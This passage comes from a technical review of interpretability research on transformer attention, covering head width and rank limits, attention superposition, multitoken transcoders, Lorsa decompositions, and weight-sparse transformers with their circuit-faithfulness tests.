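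Narrow heads also fail at in-context regression, in which a model sees examples of a linear function and must predict its value at a new point. In *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers with eight heads per layer. The models solved the task only when their heads were nearly as wide as the input.

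Kuang and colleagues replace W_QK with a structured matrix built from small blocks and fixed reorderings, which can have full rank with far fewer parameters and without wide heads in the usual sense. For a residual width of 1,024, one such matrix has 65,536 parameters, while the query and key matrices of an ordinary head of width 64 have 131,072 and give a rank of only 64. On the regression task, heads with the structured matrix beat standard attention at every compute budget. A model can therefore have high-rank heads without having fewer of them, although they did not study whether people could interpret these heads.

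### When extra width cannot replace heads

For some functions, the number of heads matters but their width does not. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) study a single attention layer that receives n bits followed by a fixed query token, with a linear readout at that token giving a yes-or-no answer. They define a function's head complexity as the smallest number of heads that can compute it, with no limit on width. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, derived most of the theorems, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

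Because the query token never changes, a position's score depends only on its own bit. Each head's contribution to the answer is a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights, which for bits x₁ to x_n has the form

(A · x + b) / (C · x + d)

where A and C are lists of n numbers, b and d are single numbers, and the bottom is always positive. Adding H of these fractions and multiplying through by their denominators gives a polynomial of degree at most H with the same sign. A layer with H heads can therefore compute only functions that some polynomial of this degree can separate into yes and no. One head can compute "at least three bits are on", but it can't compute "exactly one of these two bits is on".

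For functions that depend only on how many bits are on, the theorem gives the exact number of heads needed, which is the number of times the answer changes as the count goes from 0 to n. "More than half the bits are on" changes once and needs one head. "Exactly one bit is on" changes twice and needs two. Parity, which is whether the count is odd, changes at every step and needs n. Heads of width 1 are enough in all three cases because each head handles only one query. Nearest-neighbour lookup needs wider heads because the query can point in any of d dimensions.

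In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove the same result for parity and show that unlimited numerical precision doesn't help either. They also prove that almost every function of n bits needs at least about 2ⁿ/n² heads.

Viswanathan and colleagues began with a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, in which a linear probe could barely detect parity in any single head's output but detected it almost perfectly in the heads' combined output. Their theorem shows that no single head can make parity linearly readable, so the result was not just an accident of training. Even with wider heads, some functions will remain spread across several. The researchers suggest using such bounds to distinguish functions that must be spread across heads from those that training happened to spread.

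These counts assume a linear readout. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, show that if the readout is a polynomial of degree D, the parity of n bits needs only n/D heads, rounded up. For 12 bits, a readout of degree 4 reduces the number of heads from 12 to 3. In a full transformer, the MLP after the attention layer can do some of the polynomial's computation.

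Wider heads can sometimes replace more numerous ones, but the model may need more parameters. In *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025) consider tasks that require a model to extract D features from a sequence, such as its maximum and minimum. D heads of width 2 can do this efficiently, but with fewer heads the parameter count can grow very rapidly as the allowed error ε shrinks. For two features and 1,000 positions, their lower bound on the parameter count with a single head grows like (1/ε)^61 at width 2 but only like (1/ε)^2.8 at width 64.

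A single head wide enough to hold the entire sequence can copy all of it, and the MLP can then compute the features. This makes the layer more powerful, but the head does nothing specific that a person could identify. Making heads more expressive can therefore shift a function from attention to the MLP, as well as gather it into one head.

### Worst cases and the interference argument

One objection to the rank results is that they concern worst cases. The proofs about nearest neighbours use points spread evenly in every direction, and Amsel and colleagues leave open whether similar results hold for discrete data such as text. They also mention experiments in which replacing the weight matrices of trained transformers with lower-rank ones did not reduce performance and sometimes improved it.

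The lookup is also unusually hard because the source is generally not close to any target. With two random targets in 64 dimensions, each dot product with the source is typically only about ±0.13, and a small difference between the two decides the answer. If the source were a copy of one target, a head using 16 random directions would give that target a score of about 0.25 and an unrelated one about ±0.06. Finding earlier copies of a token is this easier kind of task.

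The relations in the interference argument are easy in the same way, which is why a width of about log m was enough for them. Extra heads there only reduce noise, and Adler writes that they "do not boost per-head expressivity". A layer can therefore need several heads to control interference while each head needs a certain width to perform its function, which is consistent with the rank results.

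The total key dimension alone does not determine what a layer can do. One head of width 64 and four heads of width 16 have the same total, but only the wide head can perform the 64-dimensional lookup. Adler's own experiments show a milder version of this. When the layer had to retrieve a message and there were only two tokens per residual dimension, one head sometimes did better than 16 very narrow ones at small budgets, although 4 or 8 heads reached the lowest error.

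Training is another reason to want both many heads and wide ones. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) trained small transformers with heads of width 4, 8 and 16 on two synthetic tasks. More heads improved performance on both tasks, and the paper suggests that each head is another independent chance to find the right attention pattern. On one task, inferring a cellular automaton's rule from context, wider heads also lowered the training loss with the number of heads fixed. The researchers believe that each head needs enough room to store information about the rule.

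## The case that a head is the wrong unit at any width

The arguments for narrow heads and for wide heads both assume that a better width would make a layer's functions fit more neatly inside its heads. Some researchers think that the functions don't follow the boundaries between heads. On this view, a layer performs far more functions than it has heads, and each function is a combination of heads, much as a feature in superposition is a combination of neurons. Changing the width would then only change the combinations, and researchers would still need a separate method for finding the functions.

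Anthropic's researchers call such a function an attentional feature. It covers both which tokens attend to which and what information moves between them. Strictly defined, attention superposition means that these features are spread over shared heads, outnumber the heads, and interfere with one another. Evidence that heads share a function is therefore not enough to establish superposition.

### Toy models of attention superposition

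The idea goes back to a toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. Anthropic trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. A skip-trigram is a pattern of the form A … B → C, in which an earlier token A and the current token B together predict C. The chosen skip-trigrams all had the same A but different Bs and Cs, like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", so a single head attending to A could not tell them apart. When there were more skip-trigrams than heads, the models encoded each one across at least two heads. Anthropic concluded that studying one head in isolation could be misleading.

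Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) corrected this account. Two heads turned out to be enough for a large number of these skip-trigrams. Take 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5:

1. A copying head attends from the current token to itself and promotes the matching answer, 4 after a 1 and 5 after a 2, whether or not a 0 has appeared.
2. A negative copying head attends to the 0 if there is one, and adds nothing. If there isn't, it attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the copying head added.

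The prediction remains if the context contains a 0; otherwise the two outputs cancel and every token is equally likely. The trained models divided the skip-trigrams between the heads rather than separating the jobs this cleanly. Even so, Anthropic's researchers were no longer certain that superposition was the best description.

The correction also changes what the example implies about width. If two heads are enough, the number of skip-trigrams a layer can hold depends on how many tokens one head can map to the right answers, which depends on its rank. Someone who saw each skip-trigram spread over two heads and responded by adding more, narrower heads would have misread the problem. (*Gated Attention Blocks* takes a different approach to removing head superposition, by changing the design of the attention layer.)

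Two other researchers designed a task, which they called OV-coherent superposition, where the last token is always 0 and the answer depends on the two earlier tokens that are numbers from 1 to 4. Each of the ten possible pairs has its own answer. Two heads of width 5 learned to attend in opposite orders of preference. One prefers 2, then 3, 4 and 1, and the other prefers 1, then 4, 3 and 2. Given a 3 and a 4, the first head attends to the 3. It does this only when there is no 2, so it promotes the answers for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attends to the 4 and promotes the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4, so the correct answer is the only one that both heads promote.

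A critic replied that one head of width 4 can do the whole task. The head attends equally to the two important tokens, and each token promotes every pair that contains it, so the correct pair gets two contributions and most others get one or none. Repeated tokens need a small adjustment. The critic argued that this was not true superposition, because the layer had enough room. One of the model's designers later largely agreed.

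The example is still relevant to the case for wide heads, which assumes that training will put a function in one head once that head is wide enough. Here each head was wide enough to do the task alone, but training divided the task between them anyway.

A third toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), comes closer to ordinary superposition. It starts with five attentional features. Feature i has an attention pattern A_i and an OV matrix W_i, both sparse. A model with only two heads has to reproduce their combined effect. It learns two numbers for each feature, m_i, which set how much of the feature's pattern and OV matrix goes into each head. If X is the residual stream, with one row per token, multiplying out the two heads gives

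output = sum over all i and j of (m_i · m_j) × A_i X W_j

followed by a function that sets negative numbers to zero. The terms with i = j are the ones the model needs. In the others, one feature's pattern moves another feature's information, which is interference. With five vectors in two dimensions, some interference is unavoidable unless the model drops features. The learned vectors formed an arrangement much like those in "Toy Models of Superposition". When the OV matrices were dense, superposition mostly disappeared.

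This model shows how two heads could hold five functions, but Anthropic supplied the attention patterns and let the heads mix them freely. A real head has to produce its pattern from a low-rank QK matrix and a softmax. Nothing limited the rank of the heads' OV matrices either, so the heads had no defined width, and the model can't show what would happen if they were narrower.

### Functions that use several heads at once

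In April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, described several attempts to find attention superposition in real language models. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. Their most successful tool was the multitoken transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce one attention layer using a large dictionary of features:

1. An encoder, like the first half of an SAE, computes the strength of every feature at every token.
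2. Each feature has a head loading vector, a list of numbers that sets how much it uses each of the layer's heads. The transcoder combines the heads' attention patterns in these proportions and uses the result to move the feature's strength between tokens.
3. A decoder multiplies each strength that arrives by the feature's output direction and adds up the results.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Features for induction relied mainly on heads already known to perform it. Another common type attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single head can do because softmax weights are never negative.

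Jermyn and colleagues tested for superposition by training a second version that bound each feature to one head. At the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to understand and attended more often between tokens with no apparent relation. They considered this moderate evidence for attention superposition. Some of the gap might appear even without superposition, because a feature that can mix patterns has more parameters than one that can't, and mixing would help even if several heads were doing the same job.

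They also tested whether a function's attention pattern and the information it moves belong together. They took features from an ordinary SAE, which is trained without regard to how attention moves information, and trained a decoder to move each one through a single head. The results were much harder to interpret than transcoder features, and often attended very broadly or did several things. So a good unit of attention probably has to include both a QK part and an OV part, as a head does.

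To look for functions that extend across layers, Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors from layer 4, one on those from layer 10, and one on both sets together. At equal error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the other two combined, roughly what one would expect if the two layers shared nearly all their active features. The researchers took this as significant evidence that attention representations span layers. If so, changing head width within a layer would not put a whole representation in one head. But both layers read from the same residual stream, so their values could share features even if the heads used them for unrelated purposes.

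More direct evidence comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into rank-one pieces. The pieces were trained so that any given input needs only a few of them, and so that removing any combination of the others, even one chosen to do the most damage, changes the output as little as possible.

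None of the query or key pieces in the attention layer examined belonged to a single head. This is weak evidence by itself, because the method allows every piece to span all the heads. One query piece and one key piece were active on almost every token, and interacted most strongly over short distances in several heads. Removing this query piece gave stronger evidence, because it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them, while removing any other query piece made very little difference.

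The heads involved seemed to read from mostly different parts of the residual stream, though Bushnaq and colleagues describe this evidence as weak. They suggest the model may use several heads to move more information than one head can read. If so, the function is spread across heads because each one is too narrow for it, and wider heads might concentrate it in fewer of them.

### The power law and the choice of one width

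The transcoders also gave Jermyn and colleagues a way to estimate how many OV dimensions different functions use. A transcoder feature can write to only one direction, so a function that moves several kinds of information should appear as a group of features with similar head loading vectors. The researchers thought the groups might fall into two distinct populations, with many small groups for skip-trigrams, which need one dimension each, and a few large groups for induction, which has to copy many different tokens.

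The sizes of the loading-vector clusters followed a smooth power law. Small clusters were common and larger ones progressively rarer, with no gap between them and no preferred size. This pattern held as the number of clusters varied over several orders of magnitude, and an SAE trained on the values from two layers gave the same result.

If functions have no typical size, no single head width will suit most of them. Suppose that a layer performs 64 functions that need one dimension each, 32 that need two, 16 that need four, and so on up to a single function that needs 64. That makes 127 functions and 448 dimensions. If the functions fill the heads as neatly as possible, without superposition, the result is:

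| Head width | Number of heads | Heads with one whole function | Heads with several functions | Heads with part of a function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 16 | 28 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 112 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 1 | 448 | 64 | 0 | 384 |

At every width, exactly one head in seven performs one whole function. Narrowing the heads separates the small functions but breaks up the large ones. The share stays constant because the numbers chosen here give every size of function the same total number of dimensions. If small functions took up more of the layer than large ones, narrow heads would do better, so the result depends on how steep the real power law is.

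The measurement is also indirect. Clusters contain dictionary features, which can outnumber the dimensions they occupy, and k-means clustering divides data into groups even where no natural groups exist. The measurement covers only the OV circuit, but the width of a standard head also limits the rank of its QK circuit.

Jermyn and colleagues suggest building transcoders whose features have a range of dimensions. A designer could similarly give the model itself heads of different widths. In the example above, if a layer had one head of the right width for each function, and training put each function in the head that fits it, no function would share a head or be split across heads.

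### Replacing a layer's heads

Transcoders reuse the original heads' attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns arise. To study this, Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild the attention scores from rank-1 QK features, each of which multiplies one number computed from the query by one number computed from the key. A head's score is already a sum of d_head such products, so the method simplifies the head only if far fewer than d_head features are active at a time.

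They struggled to reproduce the patterns accurately under this condition. About a thousand induction features accounted for almost all of what they could reproduce, however many others they added. They suspected that a reasonable number of rank-1 features might not be enough, although a training problem could also explain the failure, and they turned to features of higher rank.

An earlier and more ambitious approach was to replace the whole layer. Jermyn and colleagues trained a layer with many more heads to produce the same outputs as the original, hoping that each new head would correspond to one attentional feature. To keep the heads simple, they added a penalty for each one:

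penalty = (‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between ½ and 1

Here ‖W‖ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it uses each of its independent directions. An example with β = ¾ and every nonzero singular value equal to 1 shows the reason for this form. Four unrelated skip-trigrams each need a rank-1 QK circuit and a rank-1 OV circuit. Splitting them across four heads reduces the total penalty from (4 × 4)^¾ = 8 to 4.

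An induction function that can match along any of four directions and copy along any of four others also costs 8 in one head. Splitting it into rank-1 heads would take one head for each of the 16 combinations, at a total cost of 16, so the penalty favours keeping it whole. The penalty thus allows each head to have the rank its function needs, whereas an ordinary model's designer sets one width for every head. In practice, some of the new heads performed particular skip-trigrams and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy. The researchers blamed training difficulties and thought the approach could probably work, but not easily.

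He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, had more success with a similar replacement by fixing the ranks in advance. In their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention or Lorsa, every head has an OV circuit of rank 1, and only the heads with the largest outputs are active at each token. They applied it to every layer of two open models:

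| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12, of width 64 | 32, of width 128 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Attention parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Attention parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

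He et al. would have preferred rank-1 QK circuits as well, but in tests on Pythia-160M the replacement became much less accurate when the QK width fell below the original 64. They kept the original width and saved parameters by having groups of 64 Lorsa heads share one QK circuit. They point out that each group is almost the same as an ordinary head, except that its output dimensions switch on and off separately. A Lorsa layer for Pythia-160M therefore resembles a layer of 96 ordinary heads with sparse outputs, and a unit very like a head still determines where to attend.

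Individual Lorsa heads were about as easy to interpret as SAE features. When a language model wrote and tested explanations for both, Lorsa scored higher in six of 24 comparisons across Pythia's layers and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. Some of the heads work together in ways people can follow. When Llama 3.1 8B processes "36+62=", three Lorsa heads attend to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

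He et al. also traced each Lorsa head for Pythia-160M back to the original heads. About half came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and a quarter from three or more, though elsewhere they put the share spread over several heads at only about 25%. By either figure, at least about half of the Lorsa heads already came mainly from a single head of width 64. Some of the spreading looks like redundancy. A Lorsa head for induction on the word "you" drew almost equally on two original heads, both of which perform induction.

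Judging by the number of Lorsa heads, resizing may not be able to give every function its own head. Splitting Pythia-160M's heads down to width 1 within the same budget would produce 768 heads per layer, an eighth of the number in Lorsa. But most of the Lorsa heads were inactive, so the number of functions may be much smaller.

Both Lorsa and multitoken transcoders probably also divide functions too finely. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) note in *HeadVis* that rank-1 OV circuits split a function such as induction into many features, when the function may be better understood as a single unit. For example, Lorsa produced separate induction heads for last names, abbreviations and Italian text.

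### What individual heads do

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small individually and estimated that at least 90% were polysemantic. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the combined outputs of each layer's heads, measured how much each head contributed to each feature's direction, and looked at the ten features to which each head contributed most. The estimate depends on people's judgement of whether ten features have related roles, and an SAE can split one broad role into many features. For example, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a different token.

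Later work has looked more closely at how one head can do different jobs. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) interprets different singular vectors of one head separately. Luger and colleagues found an unusually clear case of a head with several roles in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier research had identified an early-layer head that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head does two other jobs. The model reads 1776 as the tokens 1 and 776, and the head attends from the second to the first. It also attends between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret". The head's queries, keys and outputs for the three jobs formed separate clusters.

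These jobs need not be in superposition because a head, unlike a neuron, can write the output of each job in a different direction. Luger and colleagues had not determined whether the line-width head does this. If it does, narrower heads could help, since three of them might do the three jobs separately. They propose a similar idea as a test, in which one would find weights for three heads that each perform one job and check that together they reproduce the original head's output.

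A second head in the same model might call for the opposite change. It helps to answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct answer, but on ordinary text it seems to have the more general job of finding and copying relevant content. The features that mark relevance vary with context, and their directions are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. The head's activations formed a continuous cloud with no clusters. Luger and colleagues were not fully convinced, but their best guess is that the head has a single job, possibly one of high rank. If they are right, narrower heads would split that job up.

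Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition exists but "have no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The attention to recent tokens that Bushnaq and colleagues studied spans several heads but is visible in each, so it may not meet this standard.

A much smaller model gives a hint of what an example might look like. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with eight heads of width 8 per layer. Its task was to label handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. The correct label always appeared earlier in the sequence, and by the end of training every head in the second layer attended to it and copied it. Each of these heads gave the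 correct label about 80% of its attention on average, but they often differed on individual sequences.

Singh and colleagues then sharpened one head's softmax so that the head concentrated on its highest-scoring tokens. This made the head better at the task when the other heads in its layer were switched off, but often made the whole model worse when all of them were active. Apparent imprecision in one head therefore seems to be part of how the heads work together, which someone who studied the heads separately would miss. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model stores its many character–label pairs in superposition across the heads, but call this idea somewhat speculative.

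### Whether the same would hold at other widths

People who favour changing head width can reply that most of this evidence comes from models with heads of conventional width, such as 64 or 128. The width itself may have caused the results, because a function that needs more dimensions than one head has must spread across several heads, and functions that need fewer can share a head. None of these studies of language models compares models that differ only in head width.

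The reply applies particularly well to Lorsa's QK circuits. Accuracy fell sharply at a width of 64, the same width as the heads Lorsa was imitating. A replacement for a model with heads of width 16 might need only 16. That result would mean that attention functions adapt to the available width, and that 64 dimensions is not a natural size for them.

A direct test would be to train one model with heads of width 16 and another with heads of width 64, then repeat on both the experiment that bound each transcoder feature to one head. If narrow heads separate functions, binding should degrade results less in the first model. If resizing only redistributes functions among heads, binding should degrade results about equally in both models, or more in the first because more functions need several heads.

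Some evidence suggests that changing head width would not remove all the spreading. Singh and colleagues found coupled heads at a width of only 8, although that is an eighth of their model's residual width, a larger fraction than in GPT-2 small. In the OV-coherent toy model, two heads divided a task that either could have done alone. Viswanathan and colleagues also proved that one layer needs several heads to make some functions linearly readable, however wide the heads are. These results come from tiny models and artificial tasks, so they don't indicate how much of the spreading in a large language model depends on head width.

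## The case for restricting connections instead of head width

Narrowing a head makes it compute fewer numbers for each token, but each number can still depend on the whole residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a head of width 1 would still read from and write to all 768 dimensions of the stream, and it could still move information from any earlier token. Some researchers therefore treat width as secondary and restrict what heads can connect to. They set most of a model's weights to zero, limit how heads exchange information, or stop heads from using most pairs of tokens.

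One reason to restrict connections is to remove the unwanted ones that overlapping features create. Leo Gao of OpenAI argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that zeroing most weights is a straightforward way to rule them out, though at "a terrible cost" in training.

An early attempt, in 2023, was the gated attention block, which limits how many heads can act on the same pair of tokens. The researchers started with small models that had learned skip-trigrams. One model had four heads and five skip-trigrams. Four of the skip-trigrams were each in a single head, and the fifth was spread across all four heads. The researchers then trained a replacement layer of eight heads to produce the same outputs. Each new head had a gate for every pair of tokens, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplied its attention weight. The penalty for two fully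 open gates on the same pair was about 3.2 times the penalty for one. After training, each skip-trigram was handled by a single head. The replacement also had twice as many heads, so the gates may not fully explain this result, and the researchers tested only toy models.

### Training a model with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted every weight matrix in the model. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, most of them with a residual width of 2,048 and heads 16 wide. Each training step worked as follows:

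1. The optimiser updates every weight, including those currently at zero.
2. In each matrix, the training code keeps the weights that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.
3. This fraction starts at 100% and, in most runs, falls steadily to its target over the first half of training.

A weight at zero can become nonzero again if one update makes it large enough. The sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000. Even when a model keeps one in 100, a neuron that could read from 2,048 dimensions reads from only about 20 on average, so reading a concept spread over many dimensions would use up a large share of its connections.

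Sparsity can also make the individual dimensions inside a head interpretable. In an ordinary head, rotating the queries and keys together leaves every score the same, so there is little pressure during training to align a feature with any one dimension. In a sparse head, the same rotation would require many more non-zero weights, because it would spread each one over several of the head's dimensions. A single dimension of the queries and keys, which Gao and colleagues call a channel, can therefore have its own meaning, and researchers can analyse channels instead of whole heads.

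### Finding and measuring circuits

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue Python code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performs well. A circuit's nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. Its edges are the non-zero weights between nodes.

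The search gives every node a switch. Turning a switch off fixes the node's activation at its average over the training data. An optimiser adjusts the switches to reduce a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. Because a switch is either on or off, it has no useful gradient, so the optimiser uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. Gao and colleagues usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

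At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Removing only the nodes in a circuit made performance on the task collapse, so the model does need those nodes.

Some of the difference may come from how circuit size is measured. Gao and colleagues mainly count edges, and a dense model has a non-zero weight between almost every pair of nodes that could be connected. A circuit in a dense model would therefore have many more edges than a circuit with the same number of nodes in a sparse model.

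### How one circuit closes a string

The clearest example is a circuit that closes strings. Python allows a string to start with a single or a double quotation mark, and the closing mark must match. The model does this in three steps:

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP layer computes two numbers. One is positive for either kind of mark and so detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
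2. A head in a later layer uses the first number as its key. Its query is the same positive number whatever the final token is, so the final token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second number as its value and copies it to the final token. A positive value leads the model to predict a double mark, and a negative value a single mark.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses one query-key channel and one value channel, so for this task the head behaves like a head of width 1. These two channels and the circuit's two MLP neurons have 41 edges in total, including those outside the circuit, which is few enough to inspect by hand. One of the dimensions the head writes to also has a clear meaning on ordinary code: it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues picked this example because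 it was clear, and not every node is as easy to interpret.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an open-bracket signal over the text so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This explanation predicts that the model will treat a long nested list as a short flat one, because two open brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a small circuit is. However, the circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

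### Whether the pruned circuits are faithful

A pruned circuit may perform a task differently from the original model. Drori (2026) tested this in a LessWrong post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, using two-layer models trained on simple stories. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, and all three sparse models still had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, as did two of them on the third task. The result of Gao and colleagues therefore does not depend entirely on counting edges.

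Drori then found that pruning could produce a circuit for a nonsensical task. After a prompt such as "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. About 30 nodes were enough to do this correctly more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for choosing the correct pronoun.

The circuits could also misrepresent the original model's attention. In the original model, one head attended strongly to the name when the model predicted a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head had no query or key nodes left, so it attended equally to every token. The head still worked because its remaining value nodes responded almost only to names. Someone who studied this circuit would learn what information the head moves but not how the original head finds it. Other nodes changed roles, including one that responded to male names in the original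 model and to female names in the circuit.

Drori also tested sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", pruning the model only on those in which the two people had different genders. A circuit could predict the pronoun in these sentences by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The original model was right about 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must mostly have matched the first person. Many of the pruned circuits instead chose the opposite of the second person's gender and failed almost completely on same-gender sentences.

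Part of the problem is that the model rescales the residual stream before making its prediction. Pruning makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies the few contributions that remain. When Drori kept the scale at its original value, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. In an important difference from Gao and colleagues, Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Drori suspects that using averages would have been more faithful, but it gave circuits of about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. A commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which unwanted nodes to delete, so that a circuit can't rely on deletions whose effects cancel out. Bushnaq and colleagues train their weight decompositions in a similar way.

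The string-closing circuit is less vulnerable to this criticism because it includes the key that determines where the head attends, and Gao and colleagues checked its parts by hand. The 16-fold difference comes from automatic pruning, which makes it more vulnerable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would fail stricter tests of faithfulness, and Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a better pruning method.

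### Interpreting one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by studying single weights. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

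To test a function, they removed the weight, then restored it only where the function was true. To pass, this had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight, and restoring it only where the function was false had to undo no more than 25%. The function also had to be false for at least half of the text, which ruled out descriptions that fit almost anything. The strictest version of the test repeated this on ten new samples of text.

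About 15% of the non-zero weights passed the test in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, and 9.6% passed in a sparse model from Drori. The rates in two dense models were 1.5% for Drori's and 0.4% for Pythia-70M. On a looser version of the test, using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

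These results support sparse training and don't depend on pruned circuits. However, the sampled weights all came from MLP layers, so the results are not direct evidence about attention. The functions also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most of the non-zero weights failed even in the sparse models, although some may have roles that a short function can't express. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, functions that used only the current token failed badly, while one that could use tokens up to eight positions back passed.

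### Why sparse weights are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is mainly because graphics chips work fastest on solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights in sparse models are scattered. On an Nvidia H100, the units that multiply dense matrices perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Training also computes a gradient for every weight, including the zeros.

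Better software could make these models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and they consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way. Wider models had a better trade-off between ability and circuit size, but the method had not scaled past tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge a year later.

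Using sparse models to explain existing dense ones may take less compute than using them as replacements. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with simple maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the sparse model and an existing dense model. In one test, they gave the dense model a double-quoted string. They then set the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to its value for a single mark, and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. They describe these results as preliminary. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead try to avoid training a sparse model by breaking a dense model's weights into sparse pieces.

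### Limiting how heads mix

Removing whole blocks of weights suits GPUs better than removing scattered individual weights. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) removes blocks of the weights that connect heads to each other. It splits the residual stream into two streams whose sum replaces the original. Attention writes only to the token stream, and MLPs write only to the context stream. It also divides each stream into one block per head. The models have 6 heads and a residual width of 516, so each block has 86 dimensions.

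Three mixing strategies determine how a head's value and output matrices can use these blocks:

- With independent mixing, a head takes its values only from its own block of the token stream and writes only to that block.
- With Kronecker mixing, a head can use every block, but only as a weighted sum with one weight per block. The first dimension of a block can affect only the first dimension of another, the second only the second, and so on.
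- With dense mixing, any dimension can affect any other, as in an ordinary transformer.

Kerce and Fox compared the strategies in models of about 29 million parameters:

| Mixing in attention | Mixing in the MLP | Weights per value or output matrix | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 266,256 | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 36 | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 44,376 | 2.50 | 3.3% |
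| Independent | Independent | 44,376 | 2.62 | 7.9% |

They describe Kronecker mixing as more general than independent mixing, but neither is a special case of the other. Independent mixing lets a head apply any linear transformation to its own block, while Kronecker mixing lets it combine blocks without transforming their contents. Kronecker mixing had the lower loss with less than a thousandth of the weights, so some communication between heads seems to help more than transforming a block freely.

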